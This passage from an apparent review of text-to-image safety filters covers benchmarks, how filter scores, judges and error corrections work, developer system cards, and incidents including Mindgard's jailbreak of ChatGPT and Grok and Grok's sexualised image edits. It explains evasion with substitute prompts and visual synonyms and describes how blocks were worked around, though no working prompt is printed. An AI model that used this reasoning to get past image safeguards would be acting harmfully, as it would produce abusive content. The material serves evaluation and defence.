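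Accuracy was almost the same on the 145 concepts held out of training, at 86.7%, 82.4% and 81.9%. Liu and colleagues put these concepts on the list for this test, so the result shows that a developer can add a concept without retraining, not that the filter covers concepts missing from the list. When they removed half the list, accuracy on an independent set of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

Liu and colleagues found that the harmless rewrites were essential in training. Without them, the AUC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. The AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt is scored as more suspicious than a random harmless one. CALM's matched pairs serve a similar purpose, since both methods learn to tell an unsafe meaning from a similar harmless one.

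### Results on other prompts

Latent Guard performed worse in later tests by other researchers. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran three prompt filters at their standard settings on 2,216 unsafe prompts and 2,400 harmless ones adapted from photograph captions.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier | 71.6% | 15.6% |
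| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.0% | 0.2% |

On equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, these rates would give Latent Guard an accuracy of about 67%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test's broad definition of unsafe, which includes company logos and political satire. Accuracy also depends on the threshold for blocking a prompt. *SPOT* reports that Latent Guard and GuardT2I frequently blocked harmless captions from the COCO collection. Kim and colleagues also used COCO but found few false alarms, possibly because they set a higher threshold for blocking.

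Later filters improved mainly by using information from the generation process, as the detector by Li and colleagues does.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt

Kim and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the AAAI conference published in March 2026. Its developers began with 12,251 prompts, used language models to make the wording clearer, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated four pictures from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and dropped prompts whose pictures did not show the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activity, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. For each prompt, annotators recorded which visible elements made the pictures risky.

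Zhang and colleagues use these notes to judge images in the benchmark. They give a vision-language model the elements noted for each prompt and ask it whether the picture contains them, rather than whether the picture is, say, illegal. The main score is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures is risky.

Across eight unprotected generators, the risk ratio ranged from 77.4% for PixArt-α to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators carry more risk because they follow instructions better. This is plausible, but the benchmark exaggerates the effect. It used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to help select its prompts, so both were bound to score high.

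Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Copyrighted characters were especially hard to suppress, probably because they look so different from one another. Of two methods that edit the model's weights, UCE reduced the risk ratio for this category from 82.6% to 54.5%, while SPEED raised it to 85.4%. Two other methods broke the model. SPEED worked much better on politically sensitive content, cutting the ratio from 91.4% to 20.1% with no loss in how well pictures matched ordinary captions.

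When a defence had to suppress several categories at once, retraining generally worked better than steering or direct edits. Zhang and colleagues also report that stronger protection usually meant worse pictures. MACE reduced the risk ratio for copyrighted characters to 28.1%, but its text-match score fell from 30.97 to 23.91. TRCE, which retrains the model, reduced the ratio to 15.7% with a score of 30.40, so the trade-off depends heavily on the method.

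They then put filters on the same generator. Without one, the risk ratio was 79.0%.

| Filter | What it checks | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 17.0% |
| Q16 | Image | 51.0% |
| NSFW-I | Image | 66.2% |
| All four together | Both | 8.9% |

Zhang and colleagues built the keyword list from the benchmark's own prompts, so its result is not a fair test. They also made the prompts state their subject clearly, which helps any text filter. Of the two image filters, NSFW-I mainly detects pornography, while Q16 is better at other offensive content. The results therefore don't establish Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that risk is easier to recognise in text than in pictures. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't measure how well the filters avoid blocking harmless content. Crafted prompts raised the risk ratio for every filter.

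### When does a stricter filter cost fidelity?

The two conditions on a substitute prompt, evasion and fidelity, can be written as inequalities. Let s(p) be the filter's score for a prompt p, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts. The filter blocks a prompt if its score reaches the threshold τ. Let x(p) be the picture that p produces and x* the target image. The prompt succeeds if

s(p) < τ and sim(x(p), x*) ≥ κ

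where sim measures the similarity of two pictures and κ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. The best match that any passing prompt can achieve is

F(τ) = max { sim(x(p), x*) : s(p) < τ }

Lowering τ makes the filter stricter and removes some prompts from this set. F(τ) falls if every prompt that achieved the best available match is removed, and otherwise stays the same.

Take a service that refuses cars but allows buses, with invented scores:

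| Prompt | Filter score | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| "a red car" | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "a scarlet hatchback" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| "a red bus" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "a bowl of cherries" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the best passing prompt is the hatchback, with a similarity of 0.95. At 0.5 the best is the bus, at 0.60, and at 0.3 only the cherries pass, so each step reduces the fidelity the evader can get. If the evader also has a visual synonym for the car, with a filter score of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.90, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 no longer affects the evader, but it still blocks customers who want a bus.

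The claim holds if distance in text tracks distance in the image. Let d be the distance between a substitute's text embedding and that of the original prompt p₀. Suppose that the filter score falls by at most L for each unit of d, and that the picture moves away from the target by at least m. To pass, a substitute must have d > (s(p₀) − τ)/L, so its picture is more than

m · (s(p₀) − τ) / L

away from the target. With s(p₀) = 0.95, L = 1 and m = 0.5, this minimum is 0.125 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.225 at 0.5. A visual synonym breaks the assumption: its picture stays close to the target, so m is near zero, and so is the guaranteed loss of fidelity. A filter that reacts strongly to superficial wording has the opposite fault, a large L, which also weakens the guarantee.

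An image filter checks the picture itself, but it may guarantee only a small loss of similarity between a passing picture and the target image. The first Stable Diffusion filter blocked pictures whose embeddings fell inside a cone around a stored concept. Suppose that the target image has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the stored concept, an angle of 66.4 degrees, and that the threshold is 0.3, or 72.5 degrees. The embedding of a passing picture must then be at least 6.1 degrees from the target's, which allows a similarity of up to 0.994. A much stricter threshold of 0.2 allows up to 0.978. The generator may be unable to draw a picture that reaches these limits.

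### Measurements of both conditions

Kim and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether filter scores track what the pictures show. They used a language model to translate each prompt into five English dialects, ran the filters on every version, and generated pictures without safeguards. The pictures hardly changed across versions, with average scores from two image classifiers moving by at most 1.9 points from baselines between about 2 and 51.

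The filters' classifications changed much more. NSFW-T's false alarm rate was 15.6% for standard American English and 43.8% for Chicano English. Latent Guard's detection rate for unsafe prompts was 15.1 percentage points higher in African American English than in standard English, while the rate for OpenAI's moderation service was 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. Random typos that moved the embeddings as far as the dialects did changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point. NSFW-T's classifications therefore depend on particular features of the wording, not just on how far the embedding moves.

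The dialect prompts came from a language model, not native speakers. The image scores measure only whether a picture looks unsafe, so two pictures with equal scores can differ in composition. Even so, the results show that a filter's decision can change greatly while the prohibited content in the picture stays about the same.

None of these tests shows how closely the images from passing prompts match their targets as the filter's threshold changes. For NSFW-T, two results allow a rough estimate of how often passing prompts produce a risky picture. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 17.0% of all prompts passed the filter and produced one. Kim and colleagues found that about 28.4% of their unsafe prompts, a sample from the same benchmark, passed it. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about 60% of passing prompts gave a risky picture, compared with 79% of all prompts when there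 was no filter. This would fit a moderate trade-off between evasion and fidelity. However, Kim and colleagues kept only prompts that their language model would translate, which probably left out the most explicit ones, so the true share among passing prompts could be higher.

Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that alter generation, SLD and PromptGuard, on unsafe and harmless requests. PromptGuard adds a learned safety text to the prompt's embedding. Among standard English prompts that produced an unsafe picture without protection, about 7% to 8% still did so with PromptGuard and 77% to 85% with SLD. On about 20% of harmless prompts, PromptGuard reduced the match between picture and request by more than 0.1 in cosine similarity, compared with 1% for SLD.

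### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that a tester runs 100 substitute prompts. Sixty pass the filter, and 30 of those produce the target image. The success rate is 30/100 = 30% of all prompts, or 30/60 = 50% of the prompts that passed. Both are correct, and a simple product connects them:

P(pass and match) = P(pass) × P(match | pass) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. If a stricter filter lets through only 20 of 100 prompts and 16 of them match, the success rate falls to 16% of all prompts but rises to 80% of those that passed. The first figure measures how well the whole system protects, and the second measures how much fidelity remains after evasion. Anyone who reports only one should identify which it is.

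The risk ratio also depends on the number of pictures per prompt. If a prompt produces two pictures, each with an independent 50% chance of showing the refused concept, the risk ratio is 1 − 0.5² = 75%, because one success is enough. Some studies that use NudeNet, a common nudity detector, such as *SHIFT* (2026), count detected body parts instead of pictures, so one picture can add several to the total.

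When used as a judge, GPT-4o refuses to score some unsafe images, so tests need a rule for counting refusals. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) counts every refusal as unsafe, while *ReVision* (2026) counts each one as a failure to detect. In *ReVision*'s test, GPT-4o refused to score 41 of 800 images, 40 of which showed public figures. Counting those refusals as failures lowered its accuracy from 78.2% of the images it scored to 61.5%. These percentages apparently cover only the images of public figures, because 41 refusals could not lower the accuracy across all 800 images that much.

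### Correcting for the detector's errors

A reported rate also depends on how often the detector is wrong. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of unsafe pictures that it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of safe pictures that it passes. If the true share of unsafe pictures is θ, the expected reported share is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

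θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of pictures as unsafe, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 pictures, the detector would correctly flag about 32 of the 35 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 48 of the 965 safe ones, so most of the apparent failures would be false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), and too low when it is above. In this example the dividing line is one third. A model that produces unsafe pictures 80% of the time would appear to do so 73% of the time. If a safeguard reduced the true rate to 3.5%, the reported rate would fall to 8%, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is.

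Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from pictures that people have labelled, and small samples make the correction unreliable. Suppose the 8% comes from 1,000 test pictures and the detector's error rates come from 100 unsafe and 100 safe labelled pictures. The basic variance formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 9%. Labelling 1,000 safe pictures instead of 100 narrows it to about 1% to 6%. Labelling more unsafe pictures would hardly help, because almost all the pictures in such a test are safe and the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then deciding how many pictures of each kind to add.

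*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, because the detector then does little better than chance. It notes that error rates from one model can be reused on another only if the judge behaves the same way on both. That assumption is risky here because an erased model may draw half-finished or distorted versions of a concept, which a detector might misjudge more often than the ordinary pictures used to calibrate it.

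### Comparing the judges

NudeNet looks for particular body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Huang and colleagues, in *AEGIS*, flagged a picture if confidence exceeded 0.5, while *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) required at least 0.6, so the two thresholds could give different attack success rates for the same pictures. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector was right only 68% to 73% of the time on images chosen because the nudity was easy to see. It missed 11.94% of cases in generated pictures with simpler content.

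Some safeguards use NudeNet both to guide generation and to grade the result. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* calls this circular because it can bias the measured safety, so it checks the images with two separate vision-language models.

Q16 covers a wider range of content than NudeNet. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings for safe and unsafe content. *SHIFT* uses both filters and counts a picture as inappropriate if either flags it. This catches more unsafe pictures but also wrongly flags more safe ones. If each filter wrongly flagged 5% of safe pictures and their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly flag 9.75%.

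Zhang and colleagues compared several vision-language models, Q16 and a pornography detector. The table shows the share of risky pictures each one detected. The last two rows use the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Judge | Explicit pornography | Blood | Illegal trade | Logos | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography detector | 97.8% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 0.3% | 17.1% |
| Q16 | 10.5% | 88.5% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
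| Qwen, given category definitions | 97.4% | 91.9% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, given stated reasons | 95.2% | 91.6% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 91.8% |

Stated reasons helped most for abstract categories. A picture of illegal trade, for example, may show only people exchanging a package, so a general definition gives the model few visual cues.

Zhang and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they appear to measure only sensitivity, because a judge that correctly passed many harmless pictures could not have an accuracy of 0.2%. The test therefore doesn't show how often stated reasons cause false alarms, a rate the Rogan–Gladen correction requires. Narrow questions can also miss unsafe content that the annotators did not list. With a larger Qwen model, stated reasons raised average recognition across all categories but lowered recognition of explicit pornography from 91.4% to 60.4%.

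Scoring vision-language models against the prompts' labels can also reward mistakes, because an image may not show what its prompt asked for. *ReVision* scored three models this way and found overall accuracies of 83.1% to 88.4%. But many of the images meant to show male nudity showed a clothed or partly clothed man, and a model that flagged them as nudity was counted as correct. *ReVision* therefore does not rank the models on that category.

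Measured performance can also vary with the test set-up. The developers of ShieldGemma-2, a safety classifier, reported an F1 score of 64.2% on a set of sexual images. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged images that are unsafe. *KidsNanny* (2026) tested the same classifier and measured an F1 score of 76.68%. The paper suggests that the threshold, the question put to the classifier or the selection of images may explain the difference.

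In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify the noise from a collapsed model as safe. They therefore use a vision-language model to assign one of four labels: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. The last label separates a ruined picture from a harmless version of the request, so it also serves as a basic check on fidelity.

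CLIP similarity measures fidelity on a continuous scale and needs no labels. However, Kim and colleagues warn that similarity can fall when style or layout changes, as well as when content is lost. A picture with the wrong number of cars may still score well.

People can judge both safety and fidelity, but their time limits the size of the test. For *SHIFT*, two annotators labelled 120 pictures per concept without knowing which came from the protected model. They only had to decide whether an object was present, which is easier to agree on than whether a picture is disturbing. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume annotators have already settled any disagreements. When labels are limited, it is better to use them to measure an automatic judge's errors and correct its results than to judge a small test entirely by hand.

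### What the usual utility scores miss

Most papers on safeguards measure the effect on harmless prompts with FID and CLIP score. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) checked whether these scores detect mistakes in the details of a picture. It used TIFA, which turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "two red cars beside a bus", the questions might be how many cars there are and what colour they are. A vision-language model answered TIFA's 25,829 questions, drawn from 4,081 prompts, by looking at the pictures. A second test, GenEval, checks objects, colours and counts on 553 prompts.

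The table gives some of the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is measured with NudeNet and averaged over five sets of sexual or crafted prompts. DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a distant safe embedding, and SAGE is a new method that Yousaf and colleagues built on DES.

| Method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
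| None | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES is the clearest example of the problem. Its FID is better than the unprotected model's and its CLIP score is only one point lower, but its TIFA score fell by 6.2%. On questions about food, TIFA fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The CLIP score stayed near 0.30 (on a scale of 0 to 1) across all question categories, so it did not show that the drop was largest for food.

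The CLIP score is still more useful than the word "illusion" suggests. Apart from a tie between DES and SLD, it ranks the methods in the table in the same order as TIFA. It mainly makes the losses look smaller. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell by about 10%, while its TIFA score fell by 17%. FID is more misleading because it can improve while the model gets worse at following instructions.

The size of the loss also depends on which detailed test is used. MACE lost 18% on TIFA and 40.5% on GenEval, where its score for colours halved. This helps explain why Saha and colleagues found far more damage than tests with ordinary captions had suggested.

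SafeCLIP did badly on both safety and utility, while SAGE combined a low attack success rate with a TIFA score close to the original's, so these results don't support a fixed trade-off between the two either. SAGE adds two terms to DES training. One stops the embeddings of harmless prompts from crowding together, and the other keeps the embeddings of similar prompts similar. SAGE's training data came from CoPro, the dataset Liu and colleagues made for Latent Guard.

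The team that reported SAGE's results also chose the tests, and SAGE's advantage is smaller on another generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Attacks against SAGE succeeded 12.2% of the time there, about ten times the rate on version 1.4, and its TIFA score was 3.4 points below the unprotected model's.

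## What tests and incidents on public services show

Most of the results so far come from models that anyone can download. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run their image generators on their own servers, so outsiders can enter a prompt and see the image but can't examine the safeguards in between. Public knowledge of these safeguards comes from company reports, outside tests and incidents.

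### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the risks, safeguards and safety tests for two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, so the card's figures describe the previous version of the service. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for the new version.

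Images 2.5 checks each request several times. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them. If the request gets through, a second model examines all the text and pictures that go into the generator, and later the finished picture. OpenAI trained this second model to reason about a prompt's intent, which should help it catch rewordings that a word list would miss. The company also filtered the training data, but it does not mention erasing concepts from the generator.

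To test the whole system, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The table shows results for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the number of blocks divided by the total of blocks and unsafe pictures.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share stopped |
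|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |

The overall failure rate was 1.09%, but the categories differed greatly. Sexual prompts rarely led to a safe picture, so protection depended almost entirely on blocking, which worked very well. Prompts about wrongdoing usually produced something harmless, but when they didn't, the system failed to block more than one in five. Some blocked requests may have been ones that would have produced a safe picture, in which case the true shares of unsafe pictures stopped are lower.

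Some of these rates are based on very few pictures. The figures for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, of which one produced an unsafe picture with Sunburst, two with Flare and four with the older Images 2.0. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. It found no statistically significant differences in how often the models showed unsafe pictures, so the overall fall from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Sunburst could be due to chance. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

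The failure rate also does not measure how often ordinary users see unsafe images, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts. OpenAI estimates that people create about 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to CIOL. If one in a million were unsafe, that would be 4,000 a week, but the card does not indicate whether the real rate is higher or lower.

The card gives no rate of wrongful refusal, and its test couldn't measure one because every prompt was meant to cause harm. The share of safe pictures is a partial substitute. It rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, both statistically significant increases, so the newer models did not keep their failure rates low by refusing more. These figures don't show how the service treats harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) tracked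 excessive refusals as well as unsafe output.

Google publishes much less about the safety of its image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) list the same safeguards in the same words, including filtering the training data, further training with human feedback, and safety filters in the finished product. Google tests its models automatically and with human reviewers during development. Specialist teams then try to make them break the rules, and evaluators from outside the development team check the results.

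None of the three cards shows how often these safeguards block an unsafe image or refuse a harmless request. Google reports picture quality far more precisely. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana 2, it gives an overall preference score of 1,079, with a margin of 7 points, based on people's choices between pairs of pictures.

The model cards for the underlying language models give safety figures only for text output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of 10.4 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the score for unjustified refusals. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* explains that such scores come from automatic tests and show only the change from an earlier model. An outsider therefore can't work out how often either model wrongly refuses a request, let alone how often the image generators built on them do.

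### Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had found a simple, innocent-looking prompt that led ChatGPT to produce graphic violence, nudity and sexualised images. The people in the pictures were fictional adults. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the prompt did not specify what the pictures should show.

Unlike the substitute prompts in laboratory tests, Mindgard's prompt had no target image, so its output did not have to match one. A prompt filter also had little to detect, because the text did not describe the prohibited content.

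The content must have come from somewhere between the prompt and the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published two months before the BBC's report, describes a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt into a detailed picture. A picture made this way may include ideas that the user never wrote down. The BBC says that the chatbot was GPT-5.4 but doesn't identify the image model, so this is only a possible explanation.

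The finished pictures also reached the researchers, although OpenAI has used image classifiers since it launched GPT-4o image generation in 2025. The classifiers may have missed the pictures or judged them acceptable. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT allow extreme gore in artistic, news and some other contexts, which makes a picture with no stated purpose hard to judge. The test shows that the system as a whole failed, but not which part of it failed.

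Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers said that small further changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images, and that OpenAI's fix for an earlier problem, nude images of real people, had failed in the same way.

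A generator that draws a "silver caterpillar with lit windows" as a train shows why blocking one prompt at a time works poorly. If the developer blocks the version with a viaduct, a user can still ask for the caterpillar crossing a bridge. Blocking every prompt about caterpillars and bridges would also stop an illustrator who wants an insect on a footbridge. Similarly, Mindgard's prompt was a slightly altered version of a widely shared prompt for funny pictures, so a broad block on similar wording would probably have stopped many harmless requests too.

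A check on the finished picture does not depend on how the prompt is worded, but in this case it either missed the content or let it through. OpenAI told the BBC that it also uses human review alongside automatic systems. Rumman Chowdhury, an evaluation expert who was not involved in the research, called the task "a game of cat and mouse", in which better protection leads to more sophisticated ways around it.

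In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the prompt also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Mindgard got images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction about content. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may produce sexual or violent output, depending on the features a user chooses and the language of the request.

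When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and its researchers had recorded the prompt working the previous weekend. Both results can be correct because these systems can respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt worked on 5% of attempts, a tester would have about a 60% chance of failing all ten times in ten attempts, and about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. SpaceXAI could also have changed something between the two tests. Neither company nor Mindgard has published how many attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated from these reports.

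The same prompt worked on two companies' services, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one generator. The problem may be how chatbots interpret open-ended requests, or both companies' image checks may miss similar content. Garraghan thought differences in training material might explain why Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's.

### An automated test of OpenAI and Google models

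EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, published in October 2026, gives a second-hand account of success rates from a test by the security company White Circle. The researchers used an automated method to create prompts designed to produce nudity. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of three images broke the rules, and they calibrated their criteria against human reviewers.

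| Company | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Google | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| OpenAI | DALL·E 3 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

Both companies' newest models in the test did worse than their predecessors. In OpenAI's own results, by contrast, the rate of unsafe pictures for sexual prompts fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 1.04% with Flare, but these figures rest on too few pictures to rule out a real increase. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas White Circle searched for approaches that worked, which can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set misses.

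Some of the gap between the two rates comes from how they were counted. If 7.8% of attempts produced at least one prohibited image among three, then between 2.6% (one prohibited image per successful attempt) and 7.8% (all three) of individual images broke the rules. Even 2.6% is more than twice the 1.04% that OpenAI reported for Flare. That difference could still be due to chance, since OpenAI's figure of two failures in 193 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

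White Circle did not determine why the newer models did worse. According to Finance.ua's *Google випустила нову модель генерації зображень Nano Banana 2.1*, Google's new model runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, whereas its predecessor ran on Gemini 3 Flash. It also costs about half as much to use. The new generator may produce nudity more readily, or Google may have changed the filters around it. The figures also don't show that models got steadily worse over time, because DALL·E 3, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, had the highest rate of the three.

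These percentages apply only to White Circle's attacks. They don't measure how often ordinary users see explicit images, and the study did not document any victims.

### Grok's image-editing feature

Grok had already produced sexualised images on a far larger scale. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users of the social network X edit posted pictures with one click. Use of Grok's image generation rose sharply on December 29. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over the following 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

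The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made and posted to X between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool identified 12,995 of these, or 65%, as photorealistic, sexualised images of people. Applying that share to the total gives the estimate of 3 million. For images of children, an AI-assisted process selected candidates, and human reviewers then checked whether the person shown was clearly under 18. That left 101 images, or 0.5% of the sample.

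Because the sample is so large, the main estimate has a small random error, about 30,000 images in either direction at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors by the AI tool matter more. The group reports that the tool has an F1 score of 95%. If it found every sexualised image but also marked some harmless ones, that score would put the true total at about 2.7 million. If it marked only sexualised images but missed some, the true total would be about 3.3 million.

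The total also depends on the definition of "sexualised", which covers people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes as well as sexual positions and situations. A nudity detector would let many of these pictures through, so the 65% can't be compared with the attack success rates in laboratory tests. Those rates are also shares of all prompts tried, including ones that a safeguard stopped, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted only images that Grok had produced and posted.

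The group did not analyse the prompts or collect the original photographs, so it could not determine whether users had disguised their requests to evade safeguards, whether they had edited existing pictures, or whether the people shown had consented. Most requests probably needed no disguise. Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute through a feature designed for easy use by the general public, which would be surprising if each image had required a way around a safeguard.

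X's later restrictions also suggest that the main problem was a missing safeguard, although only the prompts could confirm this. On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but didn't screen their requests. On January 14, it added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people. It would have had little reason to add them if effective restrictions of that kind had already existed.

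A service that accepts plain requests for an image first needs a rule against that image and a check that enforces it. Covering more unusual wordings does little for such a service, though it helps when users disguise their requests.

Regulators responded to the images as well as the technical failure. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation. An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from December 2, 2026. After Mindgard's findings on ChatGPT, the British government told the BBC that safeguards were improving but there was "more to do". It said its AI Security Institute would keep working with developers to strengthen security before they release new models.

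### Agreement and conflict with laboratory results

Safeguards on the public services and the older open models fail most often on the same kinds of content. In OpenAI's test, the safeguards stopped the largest share of sexual content, a slightly smaller share of violence and a much smaller share of wrongdoing. Yin and colleagues found the same order when they erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The systems have little in common, so the likely explanation is that a crime is harder to recognise in a picture than a nude body.

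Laboratory tests also suggest that several layers together work much better than one. The full *InGuard* system let unsafe images through almost as rarely as Sunburst did, though this similarity is partly a coincidence, because the *InGuard* test included harmless requests and OpenAI used only adversarial ones. OpenAI's moderation service on its own missed most of the unsafe prompts in Kim and colleagues' test. A weak result for one text filter is therefore poor evidence of how well a complete service works.

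The evidence conflicts on whether attacks carry over from one model to another. MMA-Diffusion's prompts, tuned on older models, worked much less well on current generators, but Mindgard's prompt worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. Mindgard's prompt uses ordinary instructions instead of text optimised for one encoder, which may explain the difference, but a single prompt doesn't establish a pattern.

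Findings about the inside of a generator are the hardest to apply to public services, because many of them depend on how Stable Diffusion removes noise and uses cross-attention. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Such a model may have no direct counterpart to the attention heads that Huang and colleagues found, or to the noise predictions that Li and colleagues' detector uses. Outsiders can't check because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

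The companies do have that access, along with records of which check stopped each request. If OpenAI and Google published the number of blocks at each layer, readers would know whether the text checks or the image checks stop more requests. Running the same system on harmless requests close to each prohibited category would measure the wrongful refusal rates missing from their cards.
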